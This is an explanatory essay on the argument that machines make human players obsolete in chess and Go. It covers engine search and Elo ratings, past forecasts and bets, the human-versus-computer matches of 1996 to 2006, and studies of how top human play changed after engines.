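# Human skill limits, machine progress and the prediction that people will become obsolete in games

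## What is the argument, and what would make people obsolete in a game?

Computer programs have played full games of chess since 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program ran on an IBM mainframe. For the next four decades, the strongest players could expect to beat the strongest programs. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. In Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory with stones, the best players stayed ahead of programs for almost twenty years more. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the very top professionals, by four games to one.

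Defeats like these feed an argument that human players are becoming obsolete, or already are. It compares two trends and runs in four steps:

1. The best human players improve slowly, or have stopped improving.
2. Machines go on improving, because their hardware keeps getting faster.
3. Therefore the best machine will pass the best person.
4. Therefore people become irrelevant to the game.

The hardware step of the argument draws heavily on the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster machines. In *Robot* (1998), he attributed the rise of chess machines to several improvements, especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. He expected general-purpose computers to begin matching people at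 more common skills over the following decades.

In an article featured in ChessBase's *¿Humanos más listos y ordenadores más tontos?* (2003), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that programs on personal computers would routinely beat people by the end of the decade, and that we would then really lose interest in chess. He also noted that the top human ratings had stayed just below 2,800 for five years.

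A forum essay, *Being Kind to Parading Emperors*, starts from a chart of the best human and machine ratings. The human slope looks nearly flat next to the machines', and the author interprets this as a plateau, a limit on how good people can get unaided. The author compares a would-be grandmaster who ignores engine advice to a driver who leaves their glasses at home, and suspects that writers, researchers, therapists and parents may face the same embarrassment.

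One can measure how fast people and machines improve at a game and calculate from those rates whether machines will overtake people. But whether that would make people obsolete depends on what they want from a game.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine is a program that plays a game such as chess or Go. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes three main parts of a chess engine. One encodes the position and generates the legal moves. Another evaluates the position by giving it a number. A pawn counts about 100, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for factors such as the king's safety. The third part, search, looks ahead through possible moves and replies.

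Search works backwards from the positions at the end of each line. Suppose an engine is evaluating move A, and the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to the engine. The engine scores A as 3, because the opponent's best reply is the one that is worse for the engine. If the first reply to move B leads to a position worth 2, then B can be worth at most 2. That is less than A, so the engine drops B without examining the other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves work without changing the answer.

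The work still grows very quickly with each extra turn. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example in which each side has 10 possible moves a turn. Looking four turns ahead, counting each player's move as one turn, means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating 1,000,000. Chess positions typically offer between 30 and 40 moves. With 36 moves, looking six turns ahead means evaluating about 2.2 billion positions. At its best, alpha-beta pruning reduces the multiplier for each turn to its square root, here from 36 to 6, which leaves about 47,000 positions. Regan describes riskier shortcuts that bring the multiplier below 2, such as looking less deeply at moves that seem unpromising.

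When each extra turn multiplies the work by 6, a machine six times as fast can look one turn further in the same time. This is the mechanism behind the hardware step, but the step as people usually state it leaves out software. Better software can also let a machine look further ahead, by cutting the multiplier from 6 to 2. Researchers call gains of this kind, with hardware held constant, algorithmic progress.

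Many later programs also learn to judge positions through self-play, or playing against themselves. Go suits this well because, as Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, it has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss, so a program can generate and mark games without a teacher. A more recent example is Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, and training made it more likely to repeat moves that led to wins. It later beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws.

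More computing power lets a program play more practice games during training and search deeper when choosing a move.

### What an Elo rating measures

To compare people with machines one needs a common scale, and the usual one is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It is a number for playing strength, set by results. Regan reduces the system to a single axiom: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given share of the points. A win is worth 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. The expected score is the average number of points per game that the difference predicts. For player A, with rating R_A, against player B, with rating R_B, it is

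E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 rating points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so A should take 64% of the points. The formula doesn't determine how wins and draws make up that share. Over a hundred games, A could reach it with 64 wins and 36 losses, or with 28 wins and 72 draws.

After a game, each player's rating changes by the difference between their actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant, which is 10 for top players. If B draws with A, B scores 0.5 instead of the expected 0.36, so B gains 1.4 points and A loses 1.4.

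A beginner has a rating of around 800, players call someone a "master" from 2200, and the grandmaster title, the highest in chess, requires 2500. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in May 2014. Thompson and colleagues compare it with the engine Stockfish's rating of 3547 in July 2021. The 665-point difference makes the exponent −1.6625. Ten to that power is about 0.022, which gives Stockfish an expected score of about 98%. At his peak, Carlsen would be expected to score about two points in a hundred games against it, for example from four draws and 96 losses. This estimate is calculated from the ratings, not taken from a match, and Regan warns that games between engines do not connect to the human rating pool.

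Only the difference between two ratings has meaning, and adding 1,000 points to everyone in the pool would not change any prediction. A rating of 2800 can therefore represent different levels of skill in different decades, unlike a time of ten seconds over 100 metres, which always represents the same speed. The statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) argued in *Are chess computers improving faster than grandmasters?* that people get better at chess all the time, but the improvement is very hard to see in the statistics because their opponents are also getting better. So a flat trend in the top human ratings is weaker evidence of a plateau in skill than it looks.

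### When the two lines cross

The argument can survive that objection, because a crossover, the date at which the best machine becomes stronger than the best person, does not require a human plateau. Imagine a machine at 2500 that gains 35 points a year and a human champion at 2800 who gains 5. The gap is 300 points and shrinks by 30 a year, so the two meet after 10 years. In general, the time to the crossover is the gap divided by the difference between the two rates. With the machine's gain fixed at 35 points a year, different human gains give these dates:

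| Human gain per year | Years to crossover | Rating at which they meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 8.6 | 2800 |
| 5 | 10 | 2850 |
| 20 | 20 | 3200 |
| 30 | 60 | 4600 |
| 35 or more | never | – |

If human progress stopped instead of continuing at 5 points a year, the machine would catch up less than a year and a half sooner. If champions gained 20 points a year, it would still catch up in year 20. The machine can therefore overtake people who are still improving, as long as it gains faster than they do until it has closed the gap. A human plateau isn't sufficient for this to happen, because if the machine stalled at 2700, people who stayed at 2800 would keep their lead.

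Sonas's figures show that these rates are easy to misread. The leading computers had improved by roughly 30 rating points a year in 742 games over fifteen years against people with official ratings. Because the rating scale largely hides human progress, that figure is closer to the difference between the machines' rate of improvement and people's than to the machines' rate alone. It is also an average over opponents of very different strength. Against players rated above 2550, computers were doing no better in 2003 than they had three years earlier. Sonas concluded that the outcome would depend on which side improved faster from then on.

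Even in hindsight, the date when computers overtook the best human chess players depends on the test. Most people choose 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but its score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of only about 58 Elo points, and six games are far too few to establish a lead of that size. The research group AI Impacts prefers 2006 in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That year the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, while the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Carlsen later raised the human record by 31 points, but the engines' lead still grew.

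Some of those 31 points may be due to chess programs. AI Impacts notes that the human record is probably higher than it would have been without them, because top players learn from them. The two lines in the chart are therefore not independent, since a program that overtakes people can also raise the human record a little.

### Outplayed, redundant or abandoned

If the line for machine skill has crossed the line for human skill, people are outplayed: the best person loses to the best machine on equal terms. The first three steps of the argument support only this conclusion, but "irrelevant" suggests much more. It may mean that people are redundant, meaning that adding a person to the machine no longer improves its results, or that human games are abandoned and nobody plays, watches or pays for them.

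Kasparov's account shows how easily losing to a machine can be confused with being replaced by one. Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, describes the 1997 defeat as the first time in the AI era that a knowledge worker lost a job to a machine. But the job still existed, and in 2003 he played serious matches against two more programs and drew both.

The conclusion that outplayed people are redundant requires another premise, that they know nothing useful that the machine lacks. A weaker player can still help a stronger one by catching its mistakes. Suppose a person overrules the engine in ten equally important positions. The team plays better than the engine would alone if the person is right in six of them, and worse if the person is right in four. Someone who always follows the engine neither helps nor harms the team's play. After losing to Deep Blue,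 Kasparov championed "centaur" chess, in which a person and an engine choose moves together, and for a time such teams beat engines playing alone.

The human partner in centaur chess usually just decided which program to trust when several disagreed, and a program now makes that choice too, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). In a comment reposted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), the writer Gwern thought it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving until the human partner became a net liability. Gwern has also sorted AI skill into subhuman, human, superhuman and one further stage, where chess now belongs. In the superhuman stage, as The Algorithmic Bridge describes it, people were no longer the best players but still understood the best play. So people can be outplayed for years before they become redundant.

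The prediction that people will abandon chess assumes that they play and watch it to see the best available moves. Kasparov once wondered whether tournaments, sponsors and the game itself would outlast a machine champion, and they have. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind doubts that a person now adds anything to a chess team with a machine, yet finds the game as popular as it has been since the 1972 world championship match. He thinks this is because spectators care about the process as well as the outcome. In his view, they find beauty in moves made by a human mind, and they enjoy seeing someone push at human limits and outdo other people. Stafford adds in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play chess than ever before.

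Kasparov calls the comparison between chess and running, which survived the car, spurious because chess computers affect how well people play, while cars do not help anyone run faster. Chess computers also affect how people enjoy the game. In Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, Sam Kahn accepts that chess is better than ever but complains that "the fun has gone out of it". Kahn misses the analysis after the game, when players and onlookers of every strength used to argue over what should have happened. After a hard-fought draw at a recent tournament, Kahn's opponent typed the game into an engine, which showed that it was full of blunders.

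## How well have past forecasts turned out?

Forecasts that computers would overtake people at chess date from the time of the first program that could play a full game. In a 1957 talk, published the next year, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their reasons. They said that computers were already designing small electric motors and composing music, that one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", that several could play rudimentary chess, and that research was moving fast. None of these reasons measures how far the programs were from a champion's level or how quickly they were closing the gap.

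The gap was about 2,000 rating points, if Moravec is right that the first programs played at about 800. To close it in ten years, programs would have had to gain about 200 points a year. Thompson and colleagues put the actual average gain between 1957 and 2019 at 37.6 points a year. Ten years after the talk, Mac Hack VI became the first program to play in a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four.

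The University of Alberta's *ComputerChess History*, written before Kasparov's defeat, attributes the failed forecast to grossly underestimating how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model electronically. That can only be part of the explanation, because Deep Blue, the machine that eventually beat Kasparov, didn't think like a person and instead examined 200 million positions a second.

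### David Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford AI professor, in a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it wouldn't, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took the bet together, according to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982). That same month the grandmaster Bobby Fischer, a future world champion, answered a reader's question about computers in *Boys' Life* (reprinted in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*). He thought a computer could eventually become champion, since that couldn't be as hard as getting a man on the moon. He gave no date, but hoped it wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

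Levy won his bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He had made bolder forecasts in 1973, in a passage that PaperBackSwap quotes. He wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He also speculated that no program would become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction.

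Levy was right about the extra ten years, as he didn't lose to a program until Deep Thought beat him in December 1989. The longer forecasts failed. Regan records that HiTech passed 2400, the rating an International Master needs, in 1988. Levy had based his doubts on a lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades, but programs could get stronger without new concepts by searching deeper on faster machines.

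Levy later changed his mind. He told the magazine *Omni* that he expected a "terrifyingly good" computer champion in due course, and he supposed that his own bet had made people want to write the program that would beat him. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reposts the interview. In 1984, a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

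### Forecasts from computing speed

Regan describes two groups with roots at Carnegie Mellon University that studied their own chess machines around 1990 and reached opposite conclusions. Hans Berliner's group, which built HiTech, ran many games between versions of a program and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, which built Deep Thought, projected that a basic search of 14 or 15 turns, with some lines extended beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400. Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, fell between the two projections, since it was good enough to beat the world champion but far below 3400.

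The Deep Blue team planned its hardware with a rule of thumb, quoted by Thompson and colleagues, that each tenfold increase in speed adds about 200 Elo points. Such a rule can be used to convert a gap in strength into a date. A machine 300 points behind must become about 32 times as fast (10^(300/200)) to catch up. If speed doubles every two years, that takes five doublings, or ten years. Sonas put the gap between top grandmasters and the best machines at roughly 300 points in 1993, and ten years later he could no longer measure one. The fit is partly luck, since software also improved over those years. Still, Thompson and colleagues later found a similar figure, 242 points per tenfold increase, in data up to 2019.

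The matches against Kasparov were too short to test the rule. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game in Philadelphia, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. IBM then upgraded the machine heavily. In the New York rematch in May 1997, the score was level after five games, and Deep Blue won the sixth and with it the match. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) describes this win as the first time a machine beat a world champion in standard tournament play. Kasparov suspected that human players had helped the machine during the second game.

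Writing a year later, Moravec used chess to support a much broader forecast, that general-purpose machines would begin to match people at more common skills "in coming decades". He estimated that the winning machine had about 3% of the processing power of a human brain, on a scale he had derived from the retina. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, but hardly anyone else, could apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency, and he took the result as support for his scale. The support is weak because he chose the efficiency after seeing the result. If the machine had needed 30% of a brain's power, he could have put Kasparov's efficiency at 30% by the same argument. The forecast is also too vague about timing to be called early or late.

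### A hundred years for Go

In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go, according to Smithsonian's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. He argued that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. *Computer Go* records that AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol the following March, 19 years after Hut's forecast.

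Hut based his forecast for Go on how weak the programs were, which was no guide to how fast they would improve, and he allowed five times as long as Go needed. Simon and Newell had made the same mistake with chess, but they were too optimistic. They based their date on what computers could already do and allowed a quarter of the time that chess needed.

Others expected brute-force computing to master Go, as it had chess. ChessBase's *Forget chess* predicted that a brute-force solution would probably arrive before any breakthrough in simulating human intuition. According to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, Hsu argued in 2007 that Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years, would make a powerful enough special-purpose machine possible within a decade. He was about right on the timing, but AlphaGo relied on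 learned judgement of positions as well as search.

### Jeff Sonas's case for a deadlock

Kurzweil's forecast of routine machine victories dates from 2003. That autumn Sonas came to nearly the opposite view, and he had far more data.

Sonas's *Man vs Machine* (2003) begins with the evidence against his view. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs mainly from games against each other. Its top program's rating had passed 2600 in about 1999, 2750 in 2002 and 2800 in July 2003, and was about to overtake Kasparov's. Sonas thought these ratings were the wrong evidence to use, so he collected games between people and programs running on the best hardware. The last seven matches and tournaments against players rated 2700 or more had all ended level, and neither side had won one in five years.

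He then measured the trend in the 742 games behind his figure of 30 points a year. The programs' performance rating, the rating that would explain their results, was 2444 in 1995–1997 and 2647 in 1998–2000. In 2001–2003 it rose by only 62 points. All of that gain came from games against players rated below 2550. Until mid-2001, programs had almost never finished an event against such players with four more wins than losses. After that they did so in seven events in a row. But players rated between 2550 and 2700 still scored 35% to 40% against them, as they had a few years earlier.

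Sonas's *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (2003) explains how the Swedish ratings could rise while these scores stayed flat. The Swedish list implied that programs gained about 40 points a year from hardware and 30 from software. Against another program, a search 17 turns deep finds everything that a 15-turn search finds, and more. The extra depth matters less against a person, who isn't looking nearly that far ahead. New programs could also exploit gaps in the opening libraries of old ones, but this helped little against people.

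The Swedish association set the level of its list using 337 games between computers and Swedish players from 1987 to 1991. By 2000 the best programs were doing worse against people than their ratings implied, and the association cut every rating by 100 points. Sonas believed the ratings had since drifted upwards again.

He also thought people had room to improve. Programs did better as a match went on, probably because the human player tired, so shorter matches would help people. Players could also get better at exploiting the machines' weaknesses. He concluded that it was "NOT inevitable" that computers would surpass people, and that the deadlock might well last another ten years.

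In *Putting his money where his stats are* (2003), Sonas used his analysis to estimate a 48% chance that Kasparov would win his match against the program X3D Fritz, a 30% chance of a draw and a 22% chance that the program would win. The match ended in a 2–2 draw.

### The matches of 2004 to 2006

The deadlock lasted about one more year. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reports that in Bilbao in October 2004, the special-purpose machine Hydra and the commercial program Fritz, running on a laptop, each scored 3½ out of 4 against leading grandmasters. According to *The Year 2005 in Review*, four programs played four of Indonesia's best players in January 2005 and won 13 games, drew three and lost none.

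In June 2005 the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world number seven, by 5½ points to ½. A 92% score corresponds to a lead of about 417 Elo points, but six games are too few to support such a precise figure. In ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), Sonas allowed for the short match and rated Hydra's performance at about 2850. That was almost certainly the best result by a computer up to then, and above the 2806 he gave Deep Blue for 1997. The chess writer Mig Greengard was less impressed by the match as a test, because Adams was out of form and had played "normal" chess with no apparent special preparation.

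Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion, was a better-prepared opponent. He played Deep Fritz in Bonn from 25 November to 5 December 2006, and during the opening of each game he could see the program's library of opening moves (ChessBase, 2006). He lost the match 4–2 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). In one of his two losses, he overlooked a checkmate in one move (The Washington Times, 2006). If he had drawn that game, he would still have lost the match, but only by a point.

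Rybka's rating on the Swedish list passed Kasparov's record in the same year. If Sonas was right that the list's ratings drifted upwards, the list alone can't establish when computers overtook the best human players. The match results, which don't depend on the list, suggest about the same date.

### What misled Sonas

His estimate of where things stood in 2003 holds up fairly well, because a machine with a large lead would be very unlikely to go through seven events without winning one. His mistake was to treat the deadlock as a trend. Even between equal players, a run of drawn matches depends partly on chance. If two equal players draw half their games, a six-game match between them ends level only about 23% of the time.

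The period was also too short to measure a trend from so few games. Donninger (2003), in *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?*, had criticised Sonas's earlier work that August for giving ratings without margins of error. Donninger, a statistician and the programmer of the chess machine Brutus, put the error at about 10 points either way after 1,000 games, and this error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. If each three-year period had 50 games against the stronger players, the error would be about 45 points for each period and 63 for the change between them. A true gain of 90 points, or 30 a year, could easily be measured as 30 or 150.

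The mix of opponents adds to the uncertainty. Sonas's *Computers vs computers and humans* (2003) reports that the program Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in two events at the same place. Its performance rating was 2740 in one event but 2620 in the other, because its opponents there were about 120 points weaker.

Preparation probably mattered more. Before their drawn matches, Kasparov and Kramnik had teams that spent months looking for weaknesses in the programs, according to Greengard. The grandmaster John Nunn noted that Kramnik had insisted on getting a copy of the program months in advance. A common method was to block the position with pawns, which left the machine's pieces little room to move and made its calculation less useful. Players who learn such methods can hold off a stronger program for a while, which makes it look as if people are improving as fast as machines. By 2005 programmers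 were learning to counter these methods, IEEE Spectrum reported. Adams couldn't get a copy of Hydra to study, so he had to play ordinary chess against it.

The two sides in a drawn match could also have played at different levels. Regan used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves in the main matches and converted each side's accuracy into a rating. The margins below are two standard errors.

| Match | Machine's score | Machine's rating from its moves | Person's rating from their moves |
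|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1996 | 2 out of 6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3½ out of 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2002 | 4 out of 8 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, 2003 | 3 out of 6 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 |
| X3D Fritz–Kasparov, 2003 | 2 out of 4 | 2955 ± 175 | 2475 ± 395 |
| Hydra–Adams, 2005 | 5½ out of 6 | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 |
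| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 4 out of 6 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |

The machine scores higher in all three drawn matches, which suggests that the programs were already playing more accurately than their opponents. But it also scores higher in the 1996 match, which Kasparov won comfortably. Only in Hydra–Adams do the two ranges not overlap. Regan cautions that the method measures similarity to Rybka 3, and that it captures a player's accuracy better than it captures the problems the player sets the opponent.

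One of the draws also depended on a human decision. In the last game against Deep Junior in 2003, Kasparov had a slight edge, gave up material for the initiative and then offered a draw. The program's team declined but agreed two moves later, according to FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003).

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds very regular progress on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The one notable jump, equal to about four years of ordinary progress, came in 2008, after the matches were over, so the deadlock ended without a sudden breakthrough. The most likely explanation is that machines kept improving at their usual pace while good preparation hid the gains for a few years, though there were too few games to rule out chance.

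### Dates and directions

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, from 1957 to 2006. Both dates are uncertain. The 1957 date relies on a rating of 800 from Moravec's chart, for which AI Impacts could find no source, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts' own history of chess trends dates superhuman play to 1997 rather than 2006. Depending on the dates used, the change took between 40 and 56 years.

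A simple trend line would have been more accurate than most of the experts. A line drawn in 1989 from a computer chess rating of 800 in 1957 to Deep Thought's 2552 rises by about 55 points a year. It reaches 2800 in about 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory and twelve before Rybka passed the human record. By comparison, Simon and Newell's forecast for chess was 30 years too early, and Hut's forecast for Go was about 80 years too late.

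Whether machines would win was usually easier to forecast than when. Fischer was right that a computer could become champion, and the University of Alberta's history was right that people would "inevitably" have to concede. But a forecast without a deadline can't be wrong about timing, and chess and Go are both games that machines went on to win.

People who doubted that programs would overtake human players usually pointed to a real shortcoming. Levy cited the programs' lack of new concepts, Berliner's group their lack of chess knowledge, and Sonas their lack of any recent gain against the top 200 players. But the doubters had no reason to think that programs couldn't win despite these shortcomings, or couldn't overcome them later.

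## Has the best human play stopped improving?

The rating list seems to fit the first step of the argument, that the best human players improve slowly or have stopped improving. Nobody has passed Carlsen's 2014 rating of 2882. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) gives the top ratings as 2720 for Kasparov in 1985 and 2872 for Carlsen in both 2013 and 2019. The top rating therefore rose by about 5 points a year for 28 years and was no higher six years later.

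But as Sonas pointed out, ratings don't show any improvement that all players share. Detecting it requires comparing players with a standard outside the group.

### Judging moves instead of results

Engines provide such a standard, because the same program can evaluate a game from 1985 and a game from last week. It scores the position after the move it ranks best and again after the player's move, and the difference is the player's loss. In chess this loss is usually measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the best move would leave a player 0.4 pawns ahead and the chosen move leaves them 0.2 pawns behind, the loss is 60 centipawns.

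An error of 200 centipawns may lose a level game, but a player who is nine pawns ahead will still win after making one. Bilalić and colleagues therefore relied mainly on accuracy, a score out of 100 that gives little weight to errors once one side is clearly winning. They also counted how often players chose the engine's top move, and how often they made inaccuracies (a loss of 50 to 100 centipawns), mistakes (100 to 200) and blunders (200 or more).

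A higher accuracy score doesn't always mean stronger play. Accurate moves are easier to find in quiet positions than in complicated ones, so a player who seeks complications may score lower and still win more games. Players who train with engines may also remember moves the engine recommends instead of working them out during the game.

### Elite chess from 1985 to 2021

For each year from 1985 to 2021, Bilalić and colleagues studied the 20 highest-rated players in the world, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. Membership changed from year to year, so the results describe each group's standard of play, not the careers of particular players. They used only tournament games at normal time limits, and left out the first ten moves, which players at this level often know by heart, and everything after move 60. That left over 11.6 million moves, half by the selected players and half by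 their opponents. They evaluated the moves with the chess engine Stockfish 16.

The top 20 played about equally well from 1985 until the mid-to-late 1990s. Their accuracy and their share of engine-approved moves then rose until the early 2010s, levelled off, and fell in 2020 and 2021. Most of the gain came in roughly 15 years, although the paper's summary describes mostly steady improvement over four decades. The improvement was steady in the sense that a statistical search found no sudden jumps in the top group's accuracy.

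The juniors did improve suddenly. In the same search, the estimated date was about 1999, with nearly all estimates between 1998 and 2000, and the juniors kept improving slowly afterwards. By 1999 a teenager with a personal computer could own an engine about as strong as the best players, and could download games that had once required a good chess library. Established players had the same tools but had already learned most of what they knew. The seniors also seemed to improve suddenly, in the mid-2010s, but few of them played in the early years, so the change may only reflect better data.

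The age of the youngest grandmaster fell over the same period. Bobby Fischer set the record at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and Judit Polgár beat it by two months in 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months, and it later fell to 12 years and 4 months. These records are evidence that children now reach grandmaster level sooner, but not that the best adults play better than before.

The top group's accuracy rose along with the rating of the best engine available to players, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, since any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate, and the internet spread at the same time. Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence largely circumstantial. They cite stronger evidence from Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), who found that West German players, who could buy chess computers in the 1980s, improved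 more than Soviet players, who couldn't. The computers helped only players weaker than the machines. If the same was true of elite players, they had little to gain until engines matched them in the late 1990s, which is about when their play began to improve.

The next generation of engines had no clear effect on human play. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, appeared in 2017, and an open-source program built on the same ideas soon followed. Ordinary engines were by then far stronger than any person, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new ones added fewer than 30 rating points.

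Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" and began to sacrifice material more often for long-term advantages. From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83. The measured quality of his moves in 2018 and 2019 was among his best, but below its peak of 2012–2013. AlphaZero's ideas may have helped him less than he thought, or they may have helped him set his opponents harder problems, which accuracy scores don't measure.

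The fall in 2020 and 2021 is hard to interpret, and two unusual years are too few to establish a decline. Faster time limits had become common, and during the pandemic many players competed from home, which earlier research had linked to worse play. Bilalić and colleagues excluded rapid and blitz games, but that doesn't rule out either explanation.

There is stronger evidence for the plateau before it, but that plateau isn't necessarily a limit on human skill. Accuracy scores, unlike javelin distances, have a maximum, and some players have averaged 97% over a whole year. Moving from 96% to 97% would close a quarter of the remaining gap to the engine but would barely show on a chart.

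The size of the earlier improvement is also uncertain. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run*, studied world champions and their opponents. Bilalić and colleagues report that this study found a rise of over 8% in the share of best moves between 1995 and 2010, compared with about 2% for the top 20. The most likely reason is the choice of players. There are few world champions, so each new one can shift the average, while a group of 20 changes more gradually. In both studies, the improvement occurred in the same period.

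That period includes both Deep Blue's victory in 1997 and the matches of 2004 to 2006. The best players were still improving while machines overtook them, and their play levelled off only afterwards. A human plateau therefore can't be why machines passed people at chess.

### Was human Go standing still?

Strong engines arrived much more suddenly in Go. Until 2015, the programs that professionals could buy played at amateur level, and professionals could learn little from them. By the end of 2017, anyone with a good computer could run a program stronger than any person.

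*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used this change to test whether people learn from machines. The researchers used the Go engine KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move as 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it gave up compared with KataGo's preferred move. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97. The average hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The analysis covers only the first 60 moves of each game, so it shows a long plateau only in how professionals opened the game.

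Kwon (2020), in *Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits*, had already concluded that the level of human play had hardly changed in half a century, without using an engine to judge the moves. Kwon measured the distance on the board between each stone and the next one played, and took long jumps as a sign that a player can see the whole board. In 73,522 professional games from 1940 to early 2017, the distribution of distances stayed almost the same from decade to decade. Players on two public websites made long jumps less often than professionals did, and AlphaGo made them much more often in 55 games against itself.

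Kwon also drew 10,000 random samples of 55 human games to check that the gap between AlphaGo and people wasn't due to chance. But this shows only that AlphaGo played differently. The distances would measure strength only if stronger players generally jumped further, and they don't. Two random points on a Go board are about ten lines apart on average, so a player who places stones at random makes very long jumps and plays terribly.

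*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) provides further counterexamples to the idea that the distance between successive moves measures strength. Leela Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaGo's successor, is much stronger than human professionals but plays at similar distances. A set of tournament engines, some no better than amateurs, plays farther from the previous move than professionals do. Since 2016, professionals have played slightly closer to the previous move than before, although their openings improved over the same years by engine evaluations. Distance does increase with rank among amateurs, which may be why it looked like a measure of strength.

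Cerioli and colleagues also found that professional style had been changing. They used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board, and combined these estimates into one number, which they call tension. When tension is high, a single move can affect several parts of the board. In professional games, tension was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since.

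Like distance, tension isn't a measure of strength, because beginners' games have even more of it than random play, and it falls as amateurs improve. The rise means professionals now leave more of the board unsettled, as engines do. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early programs such as Crazy Stone. That seems doubtful, since those programs were far weaker than professionals. The starting date is also uncertain, because there are only about 150 games in each four-year period. But if the change began in 2008, human players probably started it themselves.

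### What changed after AlphaGo

In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) used Leela Zero to evaluate the first 30 moves of 25,033 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when the first superhuman engine became publicly available, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, this loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. Players made fewer large errors, and the loss from their worst mistake in a game shrank by 4 to 7 points.

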